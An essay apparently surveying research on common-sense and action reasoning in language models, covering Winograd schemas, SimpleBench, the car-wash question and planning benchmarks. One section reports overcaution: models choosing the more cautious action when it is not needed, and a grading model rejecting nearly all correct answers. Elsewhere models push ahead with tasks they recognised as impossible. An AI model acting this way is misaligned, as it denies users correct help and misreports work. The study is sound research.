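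These programs mostly learned which category a thing belongs to. Unlike Cyc's staff, they also had to rely on existing text, and people seldom write down what everybody knows. A robot waiter shouldn't pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but Davis and Marcus asked how often any text mentions that. They suspected that much of common sense consists of a vast number of facts that each come up very rarely.

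### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model doesn't compile a list of facts. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability. The usual measure of error is:

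```
loss = −log p( actual next word | all the words before it )
```

A network might have to predict the next word of "I stuck a pin in a carrot, and when I pulled the pin out there was a hole in the ...", an example adapted from Davis and Marcus. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives "carrot" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Counting which words appear together won't help much, because "pin" and "carrot" are both in the sentence. To do well on many sentences like this one, the network needs something that works like the knowledge that a sharp object makes a hole in a softer one. Sentences about nails in wood and forks in potatoes push the weights in a similar direction, so the network can end up with something general enough to handle a pair of objects that no text has mentioned together.

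A language model has no line that states the fact about carrots, so a mistake is hard to find and correct, and consistency is not guaranteed. A rule in logic that begins with "for all x" applies in the same way to every x, whereas a network's answer may change with the wording or the numbers in a question.

On the other hand, nobody has to choose a vocabulary, think of the exceptions, or decide how general each fact should be. Davis and Marcus asked, for example, whether a rule about pins and carrots should also cover a pin in water, where the hole fills up at once.

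### What seemed out of reach in 2015

Davis and Marcus opened their article with questions that anyone can answer. Who is taller, Prince William or his baby son? Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? They used Google Translate to show what translation based on the statistics of nearby words could and could not do. It correctly translated "The electrician is working" into German with a verb that means "labors", and "The telephone is working" with one that means "functions". But when they put a few words between the noun and the verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", it used each verb with the wrong subject.

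Davis and Marcus's hardest example was the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer, Jack Woltz, finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. To follow it, a viewer has to understand that Tom Hagen put the head there to make Woltz realize that Hagen could have him killed, and that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would recognize this purpose. Davis and Marcus wrote that such inferences "lie far beyond anything in artificial intelligence".

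Today's leading language models answer the opening questions easily and can explain the horse's head. But *The Godfather* is one of the most discussed films ever made, and the article itself has been online for a decade, so the explanations may have been in the training data, which makes this weaker evidence of everyday knowledge than it seems. The same is true of success on any published test. Davis and Marcus complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks for common sense, but a footnote in their article pointed to a collection of puzzles that soon became a benchmark.

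### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque, who had worked on logics of belief in the 1980s, proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In Turing's test a program has to pass for a human in conversation, and programs had learned to get by with jokes and evasions. Levesque wanted questions with a right answer. He named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published this pair in the early 1970s:

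- The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

The question is who "they" are. "They" refers to the council in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is identical, so answering requires knowing how councils and demonstrators usually relate to violence. Each schema has two versions that differ in a word or short phrase, and the change reverses the answer, so a program that always picks the first noun will get exactly half of them right. Levesque also required that no simple statistical test on a large body of text reveal the answer.

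At first the challenge looked as hard as he intended. A 2016 competition in New York offered $25,000 to any program that got 90% right, and the best entry scored 58%.

Language models then solved it in about three years. The basic method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which sentence the model finds more probable:

```
p( "... because the city council feared violence" )
p( "... because the demonstrators feared violence" )
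```

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 got about 71% of the standard collection right this way, with no special training. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had crowdworkers write about 44,000 similar problems. A model given extra training on these problems scored 90% on the original collection, not far below the human score.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 history of the challenge, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accepted that models had beaten the test, but not that the models had acquired common sense. One reason was that some schemas were easier than they looked. When a tree has crashed through the roof and "I have to get it repaired", a model can pick the roof simply because "repaired" goes with roofs much more often than with trees. Another reason was that many of the sentences were on the web, so models could have been trained on them. In 2021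 Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that scores fell when a model got credit only for solving both versions of a schema.

Levesque designed the Winograd schemas so that word statistics wouldn't solve them, but a system trained only on word statistics did. Either such training can produce common sense, or resolving pronouns was a worse test of it than he thought. Testing systems on more pronouns couldn't settle which, so the critics weren't necessarily changing the standard just because a system had met it.

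### Alice's brother

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a test that is harder to pass by memory alone. They changed only the numbers in one very easy question: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

The language models of 2024 answered inconsistently from one version to another. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, though the two differed only in how many brothers and sisters Alice had. A program with a logical definition of "sister" would get every version right or, if the definition were faulty, make the same mistake each time. Over four versions, with at least 30 tries at each, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models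 stayed below 40%, and some never answered correctly. The models often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers.

The researchers then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the first sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | the original problem |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | family relations |
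| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | adding the numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | counting Alice as a girl |

The models did well on the last three, and the swings mostly disappeared. So they could handle family relationships, add, and count Alice among the girls, but they didn't reliably combine these skills when the question was about her brother.

Then the original question became famous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the question was published, got almost every version right, and did as well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished variant that featured both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original was in the training data. To test whether that could explain the pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near perfect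 on most versions, but it still did poorly on the variant. This shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a published problem without being able to solve a similar one reliably, though it doesn't prove that training on the problem explains Claude's results.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right on a version about male and female friends, which included a sentence to remove any ambiguity, but its accuracy still varied widely between versions. It scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were the exceptions. They averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder versions, and their scores varied only a little. The newest models in the study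 date from 2025, so it doesn't show whether accuracy still varies as widely in the models of late 2026. The researchers also acknowledged that their problems were all similar.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has results for leading models over a longer period. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time, social situations and verbal traps, and are meant to be easy for people and hard for models. In one sample question, Beth drops ice cubes into a frying pan while she fries an egg. She adds four in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth, an average of five a minute. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The arithmetic gives 11 cubes for the third minute and 20 in all, but the realistic answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. McCarthy would have recognized this as a question about the effects of an action.

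Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o got 17.8% and its smaller version only 10.7%, which suggests that the wrong answers attracted them. As Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page explains, a model answers the whole set five times and its score is the average. The highest scores have since risen like this:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
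| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | *Nine people* | *83.7%* |

The first two scores come from the leaderboard that SimpleBench published in November 2025, and the third comes from its later introduction. In June, Claude Fable took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The last score comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8 by the browser company Tabbit. In that record, GPT-6 Astra Pro was a tenth of a point behind Claude Fable 5.1.

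So did models overtake people in the summer of 2026? The human score can't support an answer that exact. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 questions chosen at random, which makes 225 answers. If we treat these as independent, the standard error is:

```
√( 0.837 × 0.163 / 225 )  ≈  0.025
```

That is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 79% to 89%. The true range is probably wider, because people differ and nine is a very small sample. Both Claude models scored within it.

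Each question also got little more than one human answer on average, so when somebody got one wrong, the makers could hardly tell whether the question was hard or ambiguous, or the person was just tired. The nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they can't represent people in general. The figures do support the larger change, with the best model scoring half as high as these people in 2024 and about the same two years later.

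### Have researchers overrated people?

A human baseline can also mislead if the people who write the questions overestimate how well people answer them. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (*Open Mind*, 2026) reexamines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements. It concludes that the earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models also had trouble with the same questions, those that invite an inference that might be appropriate but that the statement doesn't strictly support.

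Suppose you read that Ann danced with Ben at the party, and somebody asks whether Ben was at the party. A sensible reader would say yes, though the sentence could, at a stretch, describe a video call. A marker who expects "it doesn't say" would mark that answer wrong. A test of strict comprehension can therefore penalize the everyday inferences that a test of common sense is meant to measure.

The paper also examined the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, as well as the answers it writes. By this measure Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, was close to perfect. This is good evidence that the information was in the network, but weaker evidence that the model would have been useful, since a user sees only the written answer. There is also no equivalent measurement for people.

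This criticism doesn't undermine the Alice in Wonderland study's evidence that models are inconsistent. If people are worse at the question than the researchers supposed, the gap between people and models shrinks. But a model that almost always gets one version of the question right and almost never gets another right is inconsistent, however well people do.

### The skeptics' case

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, published in January 2025, Davis and Marcus looked back at their 2015 article and found that much of what it had raised was still unsolved. They had tested GPT-3 in 2020 and found ludicrous misunderstandings of everyday life. Newer models no longer made those mistakes but made others. One had an astronaut on the far side of the moon looking at the earth. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. "Any one example can be fixed", they wrote,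 but more would keep coming because nobody had found a robust solution. They thought researchers would have to work directly on how to reason about things that occupy space and persist through time, instead of hoping this ability would emerge from enough text and video.

Embarrassing examples show that models make errors, but not how often, and with so many people looking, even a very reliable system would produce some. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 varied questions designed to make models fail, the best model's error rate fell from 58% to 13% in two years. None of the improvement came from the kind of explicit theory of objects that Davis and Marcus recommended. Memorizing answers to particular puzzles is unlikely to explain so large an improvement by itself, though some of the questions are public and others may have leaked.

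The skeptics' point about robustness has held up better. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper from November, measured robustness directly with 544 elementary questions, arranged in groups of four close variations. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variation in a group right on every try. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

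These models could solve every group some of the time, so they mostly had the ability but failed to use it consistently. This inconsistency is much milder than it was with the question about Alice's brother, but it would still matter in a robot waiter that serves hundreds of glasses a night. The exam also measures common sense less than its name suggests, since only 16 of its questions come under "commonsense and physical reasoning". Many of the others are about counting or following instructions.

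Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. Davis and Marcus had made a similar point in 2015 with a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. Anyone who looks at it assumes that there is a table under the yellow tablecloth and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a new test of such inferences, which the company built with Scale AI. One picture shows a long shelf of law journals with enough gaps for two more books. When asked whether two more would fit, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three tries that there was too little space. All three also said that the taut chains of a horse-drawn plow were hanging slack. Elorian presumably chose its examples because models fail on them, so they don't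 show how often models make such mistakes. But the models got the shelf question wrong on every try, which looks more like a current limit on what they can see than like carelessness.

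## Do language models notice what an action requires when nobody says so?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). That would leave the car at home. The need to have the car at the car wash is an unstated condition, meaning something the plan requires but the request doesn't mention.

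In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes how Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the car wash question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose driving. Opper then ran every model ten times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never, for a total of 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%.

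Most of the wrong answers cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking. Some of the right answers also relied on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might need the car to be there, but still chose walking.

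Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive", a higher share than for 46 of the 53 models. The article gives the number as 48, which doesn't match its own list. The comparison is rough because the people answered only once each, by choosing between two buttons, and had little reason to stop and think. Ten tries are also too few to measure one model's success rate precisely. GPT-5 got seven right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

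The question soon lost much of its value as a test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that it no longer works because "it's been learned". On a later page where Opper lets models vote on the question, one model cited the published test to support its answer. Danilevsky's colleague Chris Hay blames the failures mostly on smaller models and models with "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older lightweight model, was right all ten times, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

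### Which old problem is this?

Two lines of logic are enough to get the answer right. Let `at_wash(s)` mean that the car is at the car wash in situation s, and let `drive` mean driving it there:

```
at_wash(do(a,s))  ↔  a = drive ∨ at_wash(s)
can_wash(s)       →  at_wash(s)
```

The first line is one of Reiter's successor state axioms. Only driving brings the car to the car wash, so if the car starts at home, walking leaves it there. The second line is the unstated condition. A program with both lines can prove that walking won't work, but without the second it can't rule walking out.

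The difficulty is therefore a form of the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action depends on. McCarthy's remedy was to assume that nothing is abnormal. This works for the rowboat, because its oars are usually there, but it fails here because walking violates the condition that nobody mentioned. Unlike McCarthy's programs, a language model has probably learned most of the relevant conditions from text, including that the car wash must be open and have water. It has to identify the one that decides the question.

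Jo calls the car-wash question a clean modern example of the *frame* problem, and repeats the claim in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). As McCarthy and Hayes defined it, the frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, and only the first line is about that. Models seem to handle that part. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time, though Jo admits that the question was leading. Jo's claim holds only if one stretches the term to include, as Jo does, having no principled way to know "which unstated facts are relevant". That is closer to what Bar-Hillel asked McCarthy in 1958, which was how a machine with millions of facts would find the few that mattered.

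### Distance against the need for a car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how the distance and the unstated condition compete. They took seven models with downloadable weights and, instead of letting them write an answer, read off how probable each model made the two words:

```
score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)
```

A positive score means that the model favors walking. At a score of +4.9, "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive". The researchers varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee. The answer for coffee should depend on the distance, but a model that applied the condition would favor driving to the car wash at every distance.

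| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | First favors driving to the car wash at | First favors driving for coffee at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance much as it did for coffee, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The need for the car moved the whole curve toward driving, but distance still mattered. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to favor driving at every distance. It got the question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with and the shift was large enough to outweigh it.

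The models had no chance to reason in this experiment, so it measures their first inclination. The format can matter a great deal, since GPT-OSS-120B favored driving on all six phrasings here but chose it only once in ten tries in Opper's test. One of Li and colleagues' two further questions is also doubtful. It asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby shop to replace a flat tire. They count "drive" as correct, although their own list of impossible plans includes driving on a flat tire.

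Cues have a similar effect on written answers. The researchers put the 500 questions in their first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to 14 models ten times each. For 19 situations, the benchmark includes versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In one, a car wash is 50 meters, ten minutes' walk or two miles away, and driving is the right answer in all three versions. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strong cue to 84% with the weak one.

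### Right answers that come from caution

A person who drives everywhere will answer the car-wash question correctly without thinking about the car. So will a model that tends to pick whichever option takes more trouble, and a test of only such questions can't detect that tendency.

HOB therefore includes rewritten questions in which the condition no longer applies. If you only want to pick up a gift card from the car wash, you can walk. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these. Llama 4 Scout, for example, was right all ten times on 67% of the original questions but on only 28% of the rewritten ones. This suggests that the models were being cautious, but it doesn't prove it, because the rewritten questions often had a different goal and differed from the originals in length by ten words on average.

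For their second benchmark, CORE-100, Li and colleagues made 100 pairs of questions. The two versions in a pair differ in only one fact, and their lengths differ by at most two words. A pair in this style would be the car-wash question asked once with the car parked at home and once with it already at the car wash. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates and had trained raters, from a pool of 22, judge every version. They kept a pair only if the raters clearly preferred one action in the first version and the other action in the second.

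The measure is called selectivity:

```
S = pA − pR
```

Here pA is how often a model picks the action that the condition calls for when the condition applies, and pR is how often it picks the same action when the condition doesn't apply. GPT-5.4 chose that action 91.6% of the time when it was needed, which looks good. But it also chose it 30.6% of the time when it wasn't, so S = 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. A model that always took the car would have S = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that tossed a coin. The ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026:

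| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | *0.965* | *0.098* | *0.867* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
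| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on pA alone, with a perfect score. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually gave the same cautious answer to both versions, so its correct answers there are not evidence that it took the condition into account. The best model did about as well as the raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

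Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, though most people would think it worse to waste a trip by arriving at the car wash without a car than to waste a minute by taking a car they don't need. A model that is unsure what the user has in mind might therefore reasonably lean toward the car. But selectivity is the better measure of whether a model responds to the condition at all.

The models also missed conditions, which caution doesn't explain. Most of the misses came from 16 pairs in which, as in the original question, some object has to be at the destination. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 on these pairs and at least 0.92 on every other kind, such as those with a sofa too heavy to carry or a shop that doesn't offer the service. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 on the 16 pairs and 1.00 on all the rest. When asked about getting new tires fitted to a car at a shop across the street,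 the models chose driving in only 46% of their answers on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes.

Models that grade answers can be overcautious too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the responses and gave it a note about the condition in each pair. The note was out of date for the versions where the condition no longer applied, and GPT-5.4 rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions. Without the note, it agreed with the answer key every time.

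### Having the knowledge and applying it

A model that recommends walking might lack the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, or might have it and not use it. Jo's results point to the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 tries at the bare question. When Jo added that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only six of 20 tries, but asking it how the car would get washed nearly always helped.

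In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues looked for the same gap on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, appeared in July 2026 and has 1,145 requests for help with tasks that can't work, with numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms a trip, at 8 yuan a trip. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. Other requests involve navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field, studying now to improve the result of a past exam, and paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then give a plan or a total as if the task were possible.

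Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Scores fell as requests included more irrelevant figures.

These percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for being hard. Four models took turns trying the candidate requests, and the researchers kept those that produced a failure. When a model noticed the trap, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the request to hide it better. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the attempts and was one of the four models, all of which are among the 12 in the results. The scores are useful for studying how models fail and, with some caution, for comparing them.

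In many of the failures, the model recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models only about the underlying fact, such as whether a funnel can carry loose sand. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have.

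The conclusion is right for these cases but unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. Some may also have warned the user and then done the sum as a courtesy, which the scoring counts as a failure. The cases in which a model never raised the problem are more interesting, but the researchers didn't ask about the facts on their own there. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They put a general reminder before each request, telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57% of the traps instead of 26%, and the share in which it raised no objection fell from 27% to 0.4%. The reminder doesn't mention funnels or compasses, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

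*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) reports a similar weakness on 100 short questions of 20 kinds. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% correctly. Questions with an unstated physical condition were one of the two hardest kinds, with an average of 40% answered correctly. One of these asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired.

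Extended thinking (reasoning before answering) added only about three points overall. On the physical conditions, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 13 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 7, but these differences are too small to interpret. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals imply three. With five questions of each kind, each score would then rest on 15 answers, so 13 points is a difference of two answers and 7 points is a difference of one. Tang also had no human scores for comparison.

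### Can a better prompt fix it?

If models have the knowledge, an instruction might be enough to make them use it. Jo tried a formula from job-interview training, in which the model states the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then recommended driving in 17 tries out of 20. It had described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the other three. Stating the goal seems to make the unstated condition explicit, so the rest of the answer can build on it.

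Other studies tried similar instructions, with very different results:

| Study and instruction | Model | Right when the condition matters | Right when it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo: state situation, task, action, result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 85% | no such questions |
| Wu and colleagues: check that the task is possible | GLM-5.1 | 26% → 57% | no such questions |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% → 43% | no such questions |
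| Li and colleagues, HOB: list the necessary conditions | GPT-5.4 | 72% → 82% | 59% → 71% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 67% → 57% | 28% → 58% |
| Li and colleagues, CORE-100: the same | GPT-5.4 | 92% → 92% | 69% → 65% |

The two studies with the largest gains tested only cases where the condition matters, so an instruction that made a model more likely to flag a problem in every case would have looked like a success. An overall score can also mislead. On HOB, Llama 4 Scout's score on all 500 questions rose by about seven points with the instruction, but its score fell on the questions the instruction was meant to help with.

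On CORE-100, Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action 31 points more often when it was unnecessary.

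Some of the models had little room to improve, but GPT-5.4 had some. All of its misses were on the 16 pairs where an object has to be at the destination, and they lowered its pA by about 8 points. Listing the necessary conditions recovered less than half a point. This is hard to reconcile with Jo's result on nearly the same question. The models, the instructions and the required answer format all differed, and nobody has yet tested which of these explains the discrepancy.

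Jo's follow-up gives another reason for doubt. With the same short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right all 100 times. But Jo had come across the problem while building an app that coaches people for job interviews, whose prompt is more than 60 lines long. When that prompt included the formula, the model was right in none of 20 tries for one user profile and in six of 20 for another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive.

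This explanation is plausible because a language model writes in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. But Jo didn't test the long prompt without those instructions. The follow-up didn't include the bare question, so it doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from the formula and how much from the newer model.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on CORE-100, SaliTrap or BrainBench for models released since September. The rise in SimpleBench scores over the summer suggests that newer models would do better. Asking them the original question would reveal little, since the answer is now widely available online. A new pair of questions would reveal more, such as a pair about a bicycle that needs a new chain, first with the bicycle at home and then with it already at the repair shop.

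## Can present systems predict what their actions will do?

McCarthy put prediction at the center of common sense, but he denied that people predict only by running simulations in their heads. His example in *Easy unsolved problems of AI* is a traveler who considers flying from Los Angeles to Dallas by way of Chicago and drops the idea because other routes are quicker. The traveler works this out by adding up the flight times, not by imagining the flights. People can also reason about many actions at once. For example, they can conclude that every flight from Los Angeles to New York takes more than four hours, which simulating even a hundred flights wouldn't establish.

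So a system might be good at working out what one action does but poor at working out what any sequence of actions could do. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks. They have also built learned world models, which are networks that predict an environment's next state from its present state and an action. These are much closer to the simulation McCarthy thought insufficient.

### Keeping track of the facts

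*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a description of a small world, such as blocks on a table or trucks carrying crates, and a sequence of up to 19 actions. The models had to say which fluents were true at the end. Answer set programs computed the correct answers.

GPT-4o listed the properties of one object correctly 88% of the time after one action, 82% after ten and 67% after 19. It was much worse at identifying which actions were possible, with scores between 27% and 42%. For all the models, the length of the sequence made little difference to how well they tracked facts that actions change directly. But in longer sequences they got worse at tracking facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected. Representing the fact that such things stay the same once seemed to require thousands of frame axioms.

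The researchers then added indirect effects. For example, a block counts as stable if it is on the table with nothing on top of it. Moving one block can therefore make another stable, though the description of the move doesn't mention stability. GPT-4o answered none of the open-ended questions about such effects correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18.4%, or seven right out of 38, judging by the published error margins. With so few questions, its true rate could be between about 9% and 33%. On true-or-false versions, where guessing would get about 50%, GPT-4o averaged between 57% and 81%, depending on the number of actions.

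GPT-4o often left out the added facts, even though the prompt explained them. Handa and colleagues suspected that it had memorized these worlds from public planning competitions, whose versions don't include the added facts.

The exact scores are uncertain, because Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. They corrected the ones they could identify and tried a simple way to improve the scores. Their program gives the model the current state and one action, has it write out the complete new state, and then makes a fresh request with that state and the next action. In a transport puzzle called Mystery, this raised GPT-4o's score on the effects of actions from 46% to 91%. With the same method, its score on the complete final state fell from 80% to 53% in a world whose description lists every connection between locations.

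Wu and Liu compared the remaining errors to the old problems of logic. In one error, a model moves a block from another block onto the table and records that the moved block is clear, but not that the block it had been on is now clear too. The comparison with the ramification problem is apt here, because the model missed an indirect effect. Their comparison with the qualification problem is looser, because the models overlooked preconditions or invented extra ones even though the prompt contained the full list.

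These models were mostly from 2024. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting what a piece of software would do. Each model received the complete state, the action and the code that carries it out, and had to list every change. The models got the new state right 97% to 100% of the time when nothing changed, but did badly when something did. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 22% of the cases with one or two changes and 4% of those with seven or more. These tests had reasoning switched off, but the models still scored only 19% to 25% on the cases with changes when it was on.

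The models did very well on cases where nothing changed and poorly on cases where something did, which looks like the frame problem in reverse. But a model that always answered "no change" would also have scored 100% on the cases without changes. The low scores on the other cases probably exaggerate the models' weakness, because answers had to match exactly and some updates depend on the time on the computer's clock, which the stored state need not contain.

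*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) isolates one reason why some changes are harder to follow than others. It uses assignments to variables:

```
x = 4            only the latest assignment matters
x = x + 5        every change since the last plain assignment matters
(x, y) = (y, x)  the history of both variables matters
```

Gemini, Claude and GPT models handle plain assignments well. On the other two kinds of operation, their accuracy falls as the sequence grows, and on the hardest problems it drops almost to zero. Missing one swap can make the final answer wrong. A few lines of ordinary code would track the swaps perfectly, so a model that can run code can use that instead of following the swaps itself, much as McCarthy's traveler did arithmetic instead of imagining the trip.

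### From prediction to planning

A plan works only if each action is possible when its turn comes, so making a long plan without trying it out requires many correct predictions. PlanBench, an early benchmark for language models, tested this ability with small puzzles. Models' plans often looked plausible but failed when a program checked them, especially after researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones.

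Recent models have nearly solved it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Flash an average of 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, without extra tools. But PlanBench's blocks problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. The table gives the number of problems that each system solved:

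| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| *Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program* | *234* | *234* |

Scorpion Maidu had won a category of the 2023 planning competition. It had 30 minutes per problem on modest hardware, while the language models needed far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency. It is still strong evidence about whether language models can plan, because the problems were new and a separate program checked every plan.

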